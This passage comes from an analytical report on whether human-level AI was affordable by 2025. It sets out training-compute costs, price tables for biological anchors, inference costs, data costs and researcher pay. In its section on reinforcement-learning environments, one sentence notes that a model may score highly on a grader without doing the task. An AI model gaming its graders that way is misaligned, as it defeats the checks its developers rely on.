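Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Acquisition costs grew about as fast, by a factor of 2.5 a year. At 2.4 times a year, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to about $1.1 billion by the beginning of 2027 (own arithmetic), and they forecast a billion-dollar training run by then from the same trend. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion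 dollars on a single run that year.

Public estimates don't show such a run in 2024, when all of OpenAI's final runs together cost about $500 million. The most expensive model in Epoch AI's list of training costs is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million in 2023 dollars. The 2.4-fold trend would have given about $300 million by then (own arithmetic), so Grok 4 looks like evidence that costs were higher than forecast.

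Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-4 may exaggerate the growth in cost. In a separate estimate of $490 million for Grok 4's training run, Epoch AI put the computation at 246 million H100-hours, or about $2 an hour (own arithmetic). Renting an H100 costs about that much, so the figure for Grok 4 may be closer to a rental bill than to an amortised cost like the one for GPT-4. At half the price, Grok 4 would fall slightly below the trend.

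There is less evidence for 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost between $500 million and $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. This press estimate uses rental prices. If amortised costs are still about half as large, Astra's amortised cost was between $250 million and $500 million (own arithmetic).

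By the paper's measure, no public estimate had clearly reached a billion dollars by the autumn of 2026, although Astra may have come close at rental prices. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date, and found that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is a doubling every year (own arithmetic), at the bottom of the 2024 paper's interval. The data cover only some models, so they may omit a more expensive run.

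Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher growth rate of 3.5 times a year. This fits Epoch AI's other figures, since training computation has grown fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year. But if GPT-4's cost had grown at that rate, the billion-dollar run would have arrived in late 2025 (own arithmetic). The next large run may settle the matter. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects it to use 400,000 GPUs, according to Infobae. At the prices and durations assumed for Astra, that run would cost $2 billion to $4 billion (own arithmetic).

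### The price of each requirement

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at an amortised cost of $40 million, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, $1 billion buys 5 × 10^26 FLOP and $1 trillion buys 5 × 10^29 (own arithmetic).

Other developers paid different prices for computation. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar bought about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and 10^18 for Grok 4. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra it bought 1.7 × 10^18 (own arithmetic), probably because Google's own chips cost it less than Nvidia's would. GPT-4's price per FLOP may therefore be two or three times too high for a developer in 2025, but it would be far too low for one in 2010, when Goertzel drew up his budget.

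The table applies GPT-4's price to each estimate of the computation needed (own arithmetic). The last column multiplies the cost of the final run once by 2.2, the median in the 2024 paper, and once by 10, the ratio at OpenAI.

| Basis of the estimate | Final run, 2020 methods | Final run, methods of end 2025 | All development computation, methods of end 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain speed × childhood | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million to $20 million |
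| Lifetime anchor | $20 billion | $80 million | $180 million to $800 million |
| Neural network, short horizon | $200 trillion | $800 billion | $1.8 trillion to $8 trillion |
| Genome anchor | $2,000 trillion | $8 trillion | $18 trillion to $80 trillion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $60,000 trillion | $200 trillion | $440 trillion to $2,000 trillion |
| Judgement from imagined large systems | $200,000 trillion | $800 trillion | $1,800 trillion to $8,000 trillion |
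| Neural network, long horizon | $2 × 10^19 | $8 × 10^16 | $2 × 10^17 to $8 × 10^17 |
| Evolution anchor | $2 × 10^23 | $8 × 10^20 | $2 × 10^21 to $8 × 10^21 |

With the methods of 2020, a trillion dollars would have covered only the childhood estimate and the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5% of the weight. Five years of threefold annual improvement bring the cost of the short-horizon network's final run below a trillion dollars, which raises the affordable share of Cotra's weight to 20% or 25%. Everything else still costs trillions of dollars or more. Epoch AI equates $244 billion with 0.8% of American economic output, so annual output is about $30 trillion. The medium-horizon run would therefore cost more than six years of American output (own arithmetic).

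No estimate for the end of 2025 puts the cost of the final run between $80 million and $800 billion. A run at the lifetime anchor would cost less than companies had already spent on a single run, and a run for the short-horizon network would cost over a thousand times more than any known run. An error of a factor of four in the cost model therefore makes little difference to which requirements were affordable. Cotra limits the saving on these two anchors to a factor of 100, which would raise the cost of the lifetime run to $200 million and the short-horizon run to $2 trillion (own arithmetic), but the first would still be affordable and the second would not. The choice of anchor and the rate at which methods improve matter much more. If methods had improved by a factor of 60 a year, the highest rate in dispute, even the medium-horizon run would have cost about $80 million by the end of 2025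 (own arithmetic).

The short-horizon price of $800 billion also understates how much money someone would have had to raise. It covers only the value the chips lose during the run, but no company has that many chips to rent out, so they would have to be bought. Under the straight-line depreciation formula, even a year-long run on new chips uses up less than a third of their value, so the hardware would cost about $2.5 trillion (own arithmetic). A shorter run would need more chips and so cost more to set up.

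Epoch AI calculated how much computation a US national project could buy with the same share of the economy that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme. Three years of funding at $244 billion a year would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is less than a third of what the short-horizon network needs, even with the methods available at the end of 2025.

The assumption of a constant price per FLOP also fails at that scale, because a buyer can't order more chips than factories make. Epoch AI projected that chip production could support runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, using 20 million to 400 million H100s or their equivalent. At those ratios of FLOP to chips, the short-horizon run would take roughly 30 million to 80 million H100s (own arithmetic). The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent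 of 1.5 million H100s. Even a government with the money for a short-horizon run by 2025 would almost certainly have been unable to buy enough chips.

These prices support the financial objection only under the more demanding anchors. The objection fails under the lifetime anchor, because xAI paid for about twelve times the computation that this anchor requires using methods from the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

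### Paying to run the finished system

The strictest definition of human-level AI also requires that the system cost no more to employ than a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that people underestimate how much difficulty this adds. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest that defined the goal as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They called this a "much higher bar" than an expensive system with superhuman abilities, or a cheap one with uneven abilities. Their test was whether AI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour.

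They gave that a 16% chance by 2043, assuming that researchers had found the necessary algorithms. It was the lowest probability in a chain of ten conditions, which also included capable robots, a large expansion of chip production and the absence of a war that derailed progress. The product of the ten probabilities was 0.4%. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities tends to produce a small number, but maintained that all the conditions were necessary.

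Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic about running costs largely because of their estimate of the brain's computation. They put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at most and rents for about $2 an hour. At Carlsmith's figure, matching a brain takes one H100 at $2 an hour, or ten at a total of $20 an hour if the software uses only a tenth of their capacity. At 10^20 FLOP per second, it costs $200,000 an hour even at full capacity (own arithmetic). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that a brain may be a poor guide to what AI needs, and gave an 80% chance that the true figure was within four orders of magnitude of theirs. But they expected hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years, which would still leave the cost of matching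 their brain estimate far above $25 an hour.

Prices have since fallen much faster than better hardware alone can explain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips have improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so other changes, such as better methods or thinner margins, must account for a further factor of at least 6 a year (own arithmetic).

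The newest models do not necessarily cost less than the ones before them. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times what OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per finished job, because longer jobs use more tokens. A Stanford study described by Quartz (2026) found that agentic coding, in which a model plans, uses software tools and revises its work over many steps, used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or ordinary reasoning about code. A single request to Astra can cost up to $33, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gavois, 2026).

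Some users already put the hourly cost well under $25. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026), written with early access to the model, claims that the model does an AI engineer's work for less than $6 an hour. At list prices, $6 buys 120,000 tokens of output (own arithmetic). The claim is based on the writers' own practical projects, not a controlled comparison with paid engineers, and covers one occupation that suits AI unusually well. Employers also still pay their staff. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, which adds up to about $9 to the cost of each working hour (own arithmetic).

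An hourly price meets the $25 test only if an hour of the system's work can replace an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, almost a year after the deadline, its researchers gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

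## Pricing the training data

A developer that can pay for the computation also needs training data. Language models train mostly on text, and larger training runs need more of it.

### Why a larger run needs more text

Developers measure a language model's size in parameters and its training text in tokens, each of which is about 0.8 of an English word. Training takes about 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token, so

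training computation = 6 × parameters × tokens.

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. Too little text leaves many parameters poorly adjusted, while a model that is too small gains less and less from extra text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, use a rule from earlier research by Hoffmann and colleagues, who put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting that into the formula gives

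tokens = √(20 × training computation / 6).

A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the size of GPT-4's, therefore needs about 13 trillion tokens and a model with 650 billion parameters. Text and parameters both grow with the square root of computation, so a hundred times the computation requires ten times as much of each. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require about 41 trillion tokens if xAI had used all of it to train the model on text (own arithmetic).

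Many developers train their models on more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues thought five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter was a reasonable guess for future models. For the same amount of computation, that means about 2.2 times as much text as the rule recommends.

### How much text there is

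Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives 440 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). Their simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each value, gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

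Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Training on good text several times has at most three to five times the effect of a single pass. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens (own arithmetic), which matches the central estimate of Villalobos and colleagues.

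Villalobos and colleagues then projected how fast developers would use the effective stock of training data. The largest training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year and held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The projection gave equal weight to this trend and to a forecast based on the computation developers could afford. In the median projection, a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Using five times the recommended tokens per parameter would move the date about a year earlier.

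None of this implies a shortage of text by the end of 2025. A training set of 15 trillion tokens that grew 2.4-fold a year for two more years would have reached about 86 trillion, roughly a fifth of the effective stock (own arithmetic). Training on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would cost $100 billion at GPT-4's price per FLOP (own arithmetic). A developer would therefore have had to spend about 200 times the cost of Grok 4's training run before running out of text.

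Later writers have mostly disputed how much a shortage would matter. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) still described existing training sets as a small fraction of the text on the web, although it reported that they were doubling in size every eight months. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a shortage would only delay developers until they found methods that need less text, because people learn from so much less. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 1.1 billion tokens in twenty years, less than a ten-thousandth of the number needed under the rule for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic). Human learning therefore shows that methods needing less text are possible, but not that anyone could have found them by 2025.

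There would not have been enough text for the more demanding biological anchors. The short-horizon network, at its end-of-2025 figure of 4 × 10^29 FLOP, would need about 1,150 trillion tokens by the same rule, almost three times the effective stock. The lifetime anchor, the one whose computation developers could afford, would need only 12 trillion (own arithmetic), so enough text existed for it. The rule comes from much smaller models, so it may not hold for the short-horizon network.

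### Web pages, licences and pirated books

Developers have paid almost nothing for most of their text. They copy it from public web pages and filter it, often starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. The main expenses are computers and staff. Developers who want to avoid copyrighted text can use free collections of public-domain and openly licensed writing. According to Kandpal and Raffel, these collections hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words each.

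AI companies do pay some owners of text. The Atlantic, Vox Media, Wiley and Reddit have all signed agreements, though usually without publishing a price. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in one year, falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article has no date and does not make clear which year the $500 million covers or whether it includes work by paid experts.

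Failing to pay for training data can cost more than paying for it. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading pirated books. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have legally bought but did not extend this to pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Only $300 million of that was due before the end of 2025, according to the schedule on AI Law Wiki. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed.

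The $1.5 billion settlement is a poor guide to the price of training text. Silicon Canals counts 482,460 works on the settlement list. If each copy cost $30, Anthropic could have bought one of each for about $14 million, roughly a hundredth of what it agreed to pay (own arithmetic). Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the two pirated collections.

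The legal risk was much larger than the settlement. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work, or about $72 billion for this list (own arithmetic). The court doubted that such a large award would survive, because other courts have found that huge combined penalties may violate due process. The settlement covers only how Anthropic acquired and copied the books up to August 2025, so authors can still sue over its models' output.

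### If developers had to pay the writers

Kandpal and Raffel calculated what it would cost to hire people to write a model's training text from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, without stopping to think or edit, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. This works out to about a fifth of a cent per word. On these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and a 40-million-word encyclopedia would cost $85,560.

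They applied this price to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost more than the training, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training was unusually cheap. Under the rule, a run the size of Grok 4's would use 41 trillion tokens, and the writers' wages would come to about $70 billion (own arithmetic).

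Kandpal and Raffel chose low values so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating. Encyclopaedia Britannica spent $32 million on its fifteenth edition before printing, almost 400 times their estimate for that much text. At Britannica's cost per word, 41 trillion tokens would cost about $26 trillion (own arithmetic).

Nobody pays these prices, and Kandpal and Raffel don't claim that anyone does. They are arguing about what developers owe the writers. They also set out the opposing view that a model learns from text much as an engineer learns from a blog post, and an engineer who earns a promotion that way owes the blogger nothing. For the financial objection, though, it matters most that the text already exists. A developer doesn't have to pay for it to be written again, and an author can license the same book to several developers, so each licence can cost far less than writing the book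 did.

The calculation shows how much the cost of AI depends on copyright law. Kandpal and Raffel compared the wages needed to write ten companies' training sets with those companies' annual revenue. The wages exceeded a tenth of revenue at eight of the companies and all of it at three. If the law had made developers pay on this scale, only the richest could have trained a large model, but no such law was in force by 2025.

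### Experts, practice environments and generated text

Web text teaches a model to continue almost any kind of writing, but doesn't by itself make it good at answering questions or finishing tasks. Developers hire people to write good answers, rate the model's answers and set tests. Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers of this work, had an estimated $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 from about 12 AI developers, an average of about $100 million each (own arithmetic), according to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*. Its competitor Scale AI had sales of $870 million that year, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

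These suppliers have moved from cheap, simple labelling to specialist work. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as software engineers to test models, claims to pay them an average of $95 an hour, according to Briefly's *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. At that rate, $100 million buys about a million hours, or 500 people working for a year (own arithmetic), and fewer after the supplier takes its share.

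Developers also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat successful approaches. The environment is the software the model works in, such as a copy of a shopping website. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few very complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of the office program Slack cost about $300,000. Sellers charged four to five times as much for exclusive use.

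In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks (own arithmetic). Barber and Denain expected spending on environments to remain well below spending on computation, but reported that sellers struggled to expand without lowering quality. Sellers could find experts, but checking the experts' work was hard. A model may also find a way to get a high score without doing the task, so each grader needs many rounds of correction. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that poor tasks are a false economy because they waste computation. Mechanize sells environments and so has an interest in higher prices, but its estimate that developers spend about $2,400 of computation on each task makes the argument plausible.

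A developer can also have one model write training text for another. In a small experiment, *LLM2LLM* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write extra examples for a smaller model, and the most expensive batch cost $3.64. Producing text at scale is affordable too. At GPT-6 Astra's list price for output, ten trillion tokens cost $500 million (own arithmetic), and a company that uses its own model pays less.

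Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much model-generated text is worth as training data. Models that repeatedly train on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing and get worse. Training on generated text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. For most other work, somebody still has to judge the text's quality, which brings back the cost of experts.

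### Data that takes years to make

A stronger objection is that some data cannot be bought in time at any price. Few public records show every step of a long project, including the mistakes and changes of plan. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether a model that does month-long jobs would need month-long practice environments, and expected the cost to be "astronomical".

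If the centre of the range in Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is right, no budget would have been enough to collect the training data by 2025. Training would need about 10^14 stretches of experience, each about eight hours long. That comes to 95 billion years of experience, or about 12 years of recording every person on Earth (own arithmetic).

But training may need far less data, since AI systems were close to managing day-long tasks by 2026 without anyone having recorded all of humanity. In software, a model can also practise faster than a person works, and a developer can run thousands of attempts at once. Practice is much slower when a job depends on other people, a market or a laboratory experiment, because a faster computer doesn't speed those up.

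Recording real projects is expensive but possible. A thousand people each working on a year-long project at $95 an hour would cost about $190 million (own arithmetic). A year-long project takes a year to record however much the developer pays, but a developer who started in 2020 could have had five-year records by 2025. Companies also have records of finished projects in their email, documents and code. Buying those would raise privacy and consent problems similar to those Villalobos and colleagues expected with private messages. By 2025, nobody could have bought a large collection of ten-year projects recorded for the purpose unless recording had begun by 2015.

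Data on physical skill matters only if human-level AI must be able to do every job, which is the strictest reading of the term. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the video on the web is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens of text, but a video of someone tying a knot doesn't record how hard the person pulls. Collecting that information takes robots or sensors, and time to use them.

Where data is truly unobtainable by a given date, the obstacle is time rather than money, which counts against the financial objection.

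### The bill for a frontier model in 2025

The table gives three estimates of what a leading developer might have paid for data in 2025 (own arithmetic). It lists web text as free because the computers and staff needed to collect it are included in other parts of C.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Licences | $0 (none bought) | $200 million (OpenAI's forecast for later years) | $500 million (OpenAI's highest forecast) |
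| Experts and annotators | $100 million (Surge AI's average customer) | $200 million (twice that) | $500 million (five times that) |
| Practice environments | $2 million (10,000 tasks at $200) | $100 million (100,000 tasks at $1,000) | $1 billion (the sum Anthropic discussed) |
| Generated text | $0 | $10 million (1 trillion tokens at $10 per million) | $500 million (10 trillion tokens at $50 per million) |
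| Legal claims | $0 | $300 million (Anthropic's payment due in 2025) | $1.5 billion (Anthropic's whole settlement) |
| Total | about $100 million | about $800 million | $4 billion |

The middle and high totals are probably too high for a single model, because most of the figures behind them cover everything a company buys in a year, and OpenAI's forecast may already include some of the payments to experts. Even so, data was no longer a minor expense. The middle total is more than the $500 million that Grok 4's training run cost, so an estimate of C that left out data would be noticeably too low.

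Even the high total would not have exhausted a leading developer's budget. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot. The high total is about a fifth of that, and the middle total is about 4% (own arithmetic). Data alone could have used up the money only if developers had had to pay for their text as though they had commissioned it. The $70 billion in wages for a training set of Grok 4's size is about twice OpenAI's total costs that year, which Fortune (2026) puts at $34 billion based on leaked accounts.

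## Pricing the researchers

The rest of C is the pay of the people who design, train and test the models. Cottier and colleagues estimated this cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

### The wage bill behind one model

The cost of the staff behind a model is

staff cost = contributors × share of their working time × years × annual cost per person.

The number of contributors comes from the names listed in the paper announcing the model, who can include people who worked on the project for years and people who helped for a few days. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a contributor gave between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. At that median, GPT-4's 284 contributors count as about 57 full-time people (own arithmetic).

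The pay estimate averages salary data for Google software engineers with data for researchers, engineers and managers across AI companies. It starts with an assumed base salary of $140,000 to $160,000, multiplies it by 1.25 to 1.4 to cover taxes and benefits, and adds $35,000 to $490,000 a year in equity (shares in the company). The median total was $330,000, with a 90% interval from $210,000 to $690,000. The middle values imply about $200,000 in salary and overheads and $130,000 in equity (own arithmetic).

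At the median, 57 people cost about $19 million a year. If GPT-4 took them two years, they cost about $37 million. The hardware used over the whole project cost $90 million, so staff made up 29% of the combined cost (own arithmetic). Cottier and colleagues put the staff share at 29% to 49% of development cost across the four models, or 19% to 33% without equity.

The largest uncertainty is how much time each person spent on the model. If all of GPT-4's contributors gave 5% of their time, they amounted to 14 full-time people and cost less than $5 million a year. If they gave 80%, they amounted to 227 and cost $75 million (own arithmetic). The 49% share is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues suspected that it was too high. Google's paper lists 941 people, more than three times as many as OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, and Google's hardware costs were unusually low because it used its own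 chips.

The estimates leave out researchers whose ideas did not contribute to any of the four models. C should include their pay, just as it includes the cost of failed experiments, so a company's whole payroll is a better guide.

### What developers were paying by 2025

OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 and gave them an average of $1.5 million each in shares that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Singh's *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history* (2025). That comes to about $6 billion. Singh also reports that OpenAI expected its share awards to equal 46% of its 2025 revenue. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) puts that revenue at $13 billion, which again gives about $6 billion (own arithmetic).

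Salaries come on top of the shares. Inc. Russia found base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for researchers in OpenAI's applications for American work visas from four recent quarters. The bottom of that range is far above the top of the range in the 2024 study, $160,000. If the average salary across the company was $400,000, OpenAI's staff cost about $7.6 billion in shares and salaries in 2025, or 22% of its $34 billion in total costs (own arithmetic). Researchers alone cost less than this, because the 4,000 employees include people in sales, marketing and other departments.

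If the 57 full-time people who worked on GPT-4 had each earned $1.9 million a year in salary and shares, two years of their work would have cost about $217 million instead of $37 million for the same research (own arithmetic).

OpenAI's British subsidiary publishes more detailed accounts. According to Világgazdaság, it spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, including £87.4 million in salaries and £167.8 million in shares. That is an average of about £2.3 million per employee, so two average employees cost more than a year's salaries for Goertzel's whole team of 33. Pay probably varies widely, since the London office also employs people in sales and government relations.

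Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* points out that the amount for shares is an accounting cost, not money that OpenAI paid out. At least until OpenAI is listed on a stock exchange, employees can sell their shares only when it arranges a sale to investors. A developer can therefore hire people it couldn't afford to pay in cash, provided they expect the company to become valuable. The existing owners bear the cost, because each new share reduces their portion of the company.

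DeepMind's accounts nearly isolate the cost of staff, because its parent company, Alphabet, evidently records the cost of computers elsewhere. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports staff costs of £473 million for 2019 and pay of £1 million a year or more for many of the leading researchers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists staff and related costs of £594.5 million for 2022 and £826.2 million for 2023. The following year's report lists £1,011.9 million for 2024, about 91% of the company's administrative expenses (own arithmetic).

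Staff costs at DeepMind thus more than doubled in five years, but the accounts don't show whether the company hired more people or paid them more. Other Alphabet companies formally employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. As FutureSearch notes, the accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average number of employees, so nobody can calculate average pay from them.

The largest reported sums are offers Meta made in 2025. Singh reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, offered senior people at competing companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million. He claimed that nobody had accepted so far, though he had a reason to portray his staff as loyal. Neither article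 names anyone who signed for such an amount, so these are reported offers, not confirmed pay.

The evidence that people changed employers is better. More than 20 OpenAI employees went to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-off bonuses for some of its researchers and engineers, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some of these were worth millions of dollars. Infobae reports that pay for the most senior researchers has risen 50% since 2022 and exceeds $10 million a year in a few cases.

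These figures give a rough estimate of the staff part of C. A thousand full-time researchers working for five years would cost $1.65 billion at the 2024 study's median and $9.5 billion at $1.9 million each per year (own arithmetic). OpenAI's costs in 2025 alone were more than three times the higher figure.

### How many researchers there were

Developers pay this much because they are competing for people with rare experience. Just how rare depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

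In late 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide. A few months later the Canadian company Element AI counted about 22,000 researchers with doctorates, of whom about 3,000 were looking for work, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*. Element AI searched LinkedIn profiles. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, a profile had to mention AI, a specific method such as deep learning, and experience with programming tools such as Python or TensorFlow. It also had to show a doctorate from 2015 or earlier, so that everyone counted had some years of work experience.

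According to *US AI Workforce*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Element AI thought that only about a quarter of these people knew the technology well enough to help a team turn research into a working application. That leaves about 5,500 people (own arithmetic). CSET compares Element AI's estimate with one by the AI company Diffbot of more than 700,000 people with machine-learning skills, and attributes the gap to differences in definition and measurement.

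Element AI (2019) found 36,524 people who described themselves as AI specialists, up from 22,064 the year before. It also counted about 22,400 people who published papers at 21 leading conferences in 2018, according to VentureBeat (2019). In 2020 Element AI broadened its definition and found 477,956 people working in the AI industry. About 1% of them did research, according to BetaKit, or roughly 4,800 people (own arithmetic). The rest worked in engineering or on turning models into products.

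Even the narrowest of these counts is far more than the 57 full-time people estimated for GPT-4, so a developer with money could have found enough people trained in machine learning. People who had already trained one of the largest models were much scarcer, and a university course is a poor substitute for that experience because few universities have large enough computers. An earlier shortage of money for computers may therefore have caused some of the shortage of experts.

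### Why doubling the wage bill doesn't double the research

When few people have a skill, employers who spend more on hiring mostly compete for the same people. Pay rises quickly, but the number of researchers grows only as newcomers finish training or people arrive from other fields.

Economists describe this response with the elasticity of supply, written e here. A 1% rise in pay brings in about e% more workers. The wage bill is pay multiplied by the number of workers, so if all employers together double what they spend,

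number of workers afterwards = number before × 2^(e/(1 + e)).

If e is zero, pay doubles and nobody joins. If e is 0.5, there are 26% more workers and each earns 59% more. If e is 2, there are 59% more workers and each earns 26% more (own arithmetic). These values of e are only illustrative. The elasticity is usually higher over ten years than over one, because a doctorate takes several years and people need time to change careers.

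A single company can expand faster than the whole field because it can hire from competitors, which doesn't increase the total number of researchers. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders of HumanLoop, a small London AI company, along with most of its engineers and researchers, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

Company accounts show how much of the growth in wage bills came from hiring. City AM reports that Anthropic's British subsidiary grew from six employees to 43 in 2024, while its staff costs rose from £3.6 million to £24 million. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, the average workforce doubled from 55 to 110 in 2025, and Infobae puts average pay at $3.1 million, up from $1.47 million. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts personnel costs for Anthropic as a whole at $1.711 billion in its latest quarter, up from $489 million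 a year earlier. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by then, more than five times as many as at the end of 2024.

The table shows how many times larger each figure became, as calculated for this report. Anthropic's total headcount is estimated by assuming steady fivefold growth over the 21 months to September 2026.

| Employer and period | Number of staff | Total staff cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
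| Anthropic UK, 2023 to 2024 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI UK, 2024 to 2025 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

OpenAI UK fits the scarcity argument best, since its staff bill rose more than fourfold while its headcount only doubled. But shares account for about two-thirds of that bill, and their value rises with the company's valuation, so some of the increase may not reflect a decision to pay more. Average pay fell at Anthropic UK, but the company started with only six people, so a few hires at ordinary salaries could have lowered the average. The figures for Anthropic as a whole are more informative because they cover thousands of employees. Most of the increase in its staff bill came from employing more people, though many of them do not do research.

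### Whether money brings in new people

High pay also attracts people who would otherwise have chosen different work. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that skilled researchers now routinely earn seven-figure salaries and top research leaders earn nine-figure ones, and cites this as a reason to expect enough talent to overcome future obstacles. Element AI (2020) reported that the supply of technical AI talent had already grown significantly worldwide in response to demand.

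The size of that growth depends on the measure. Element AI's count of self-described specialists rose 66% in about a year, but some of them may have just changed their job titles when AI became fashionable. The number of conference authors, who had at least completed some research, rose 19% between 2017 and 2018 and 36% between 2015 and 2018. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* used LinkedIn data to count researchers with machine-learning skills at five large companies, and found 27% more in June 2020 than a year earlier. Some of the additional researchers probably came from universities or smaller companies, so the field as a whole may have grown more slowly.

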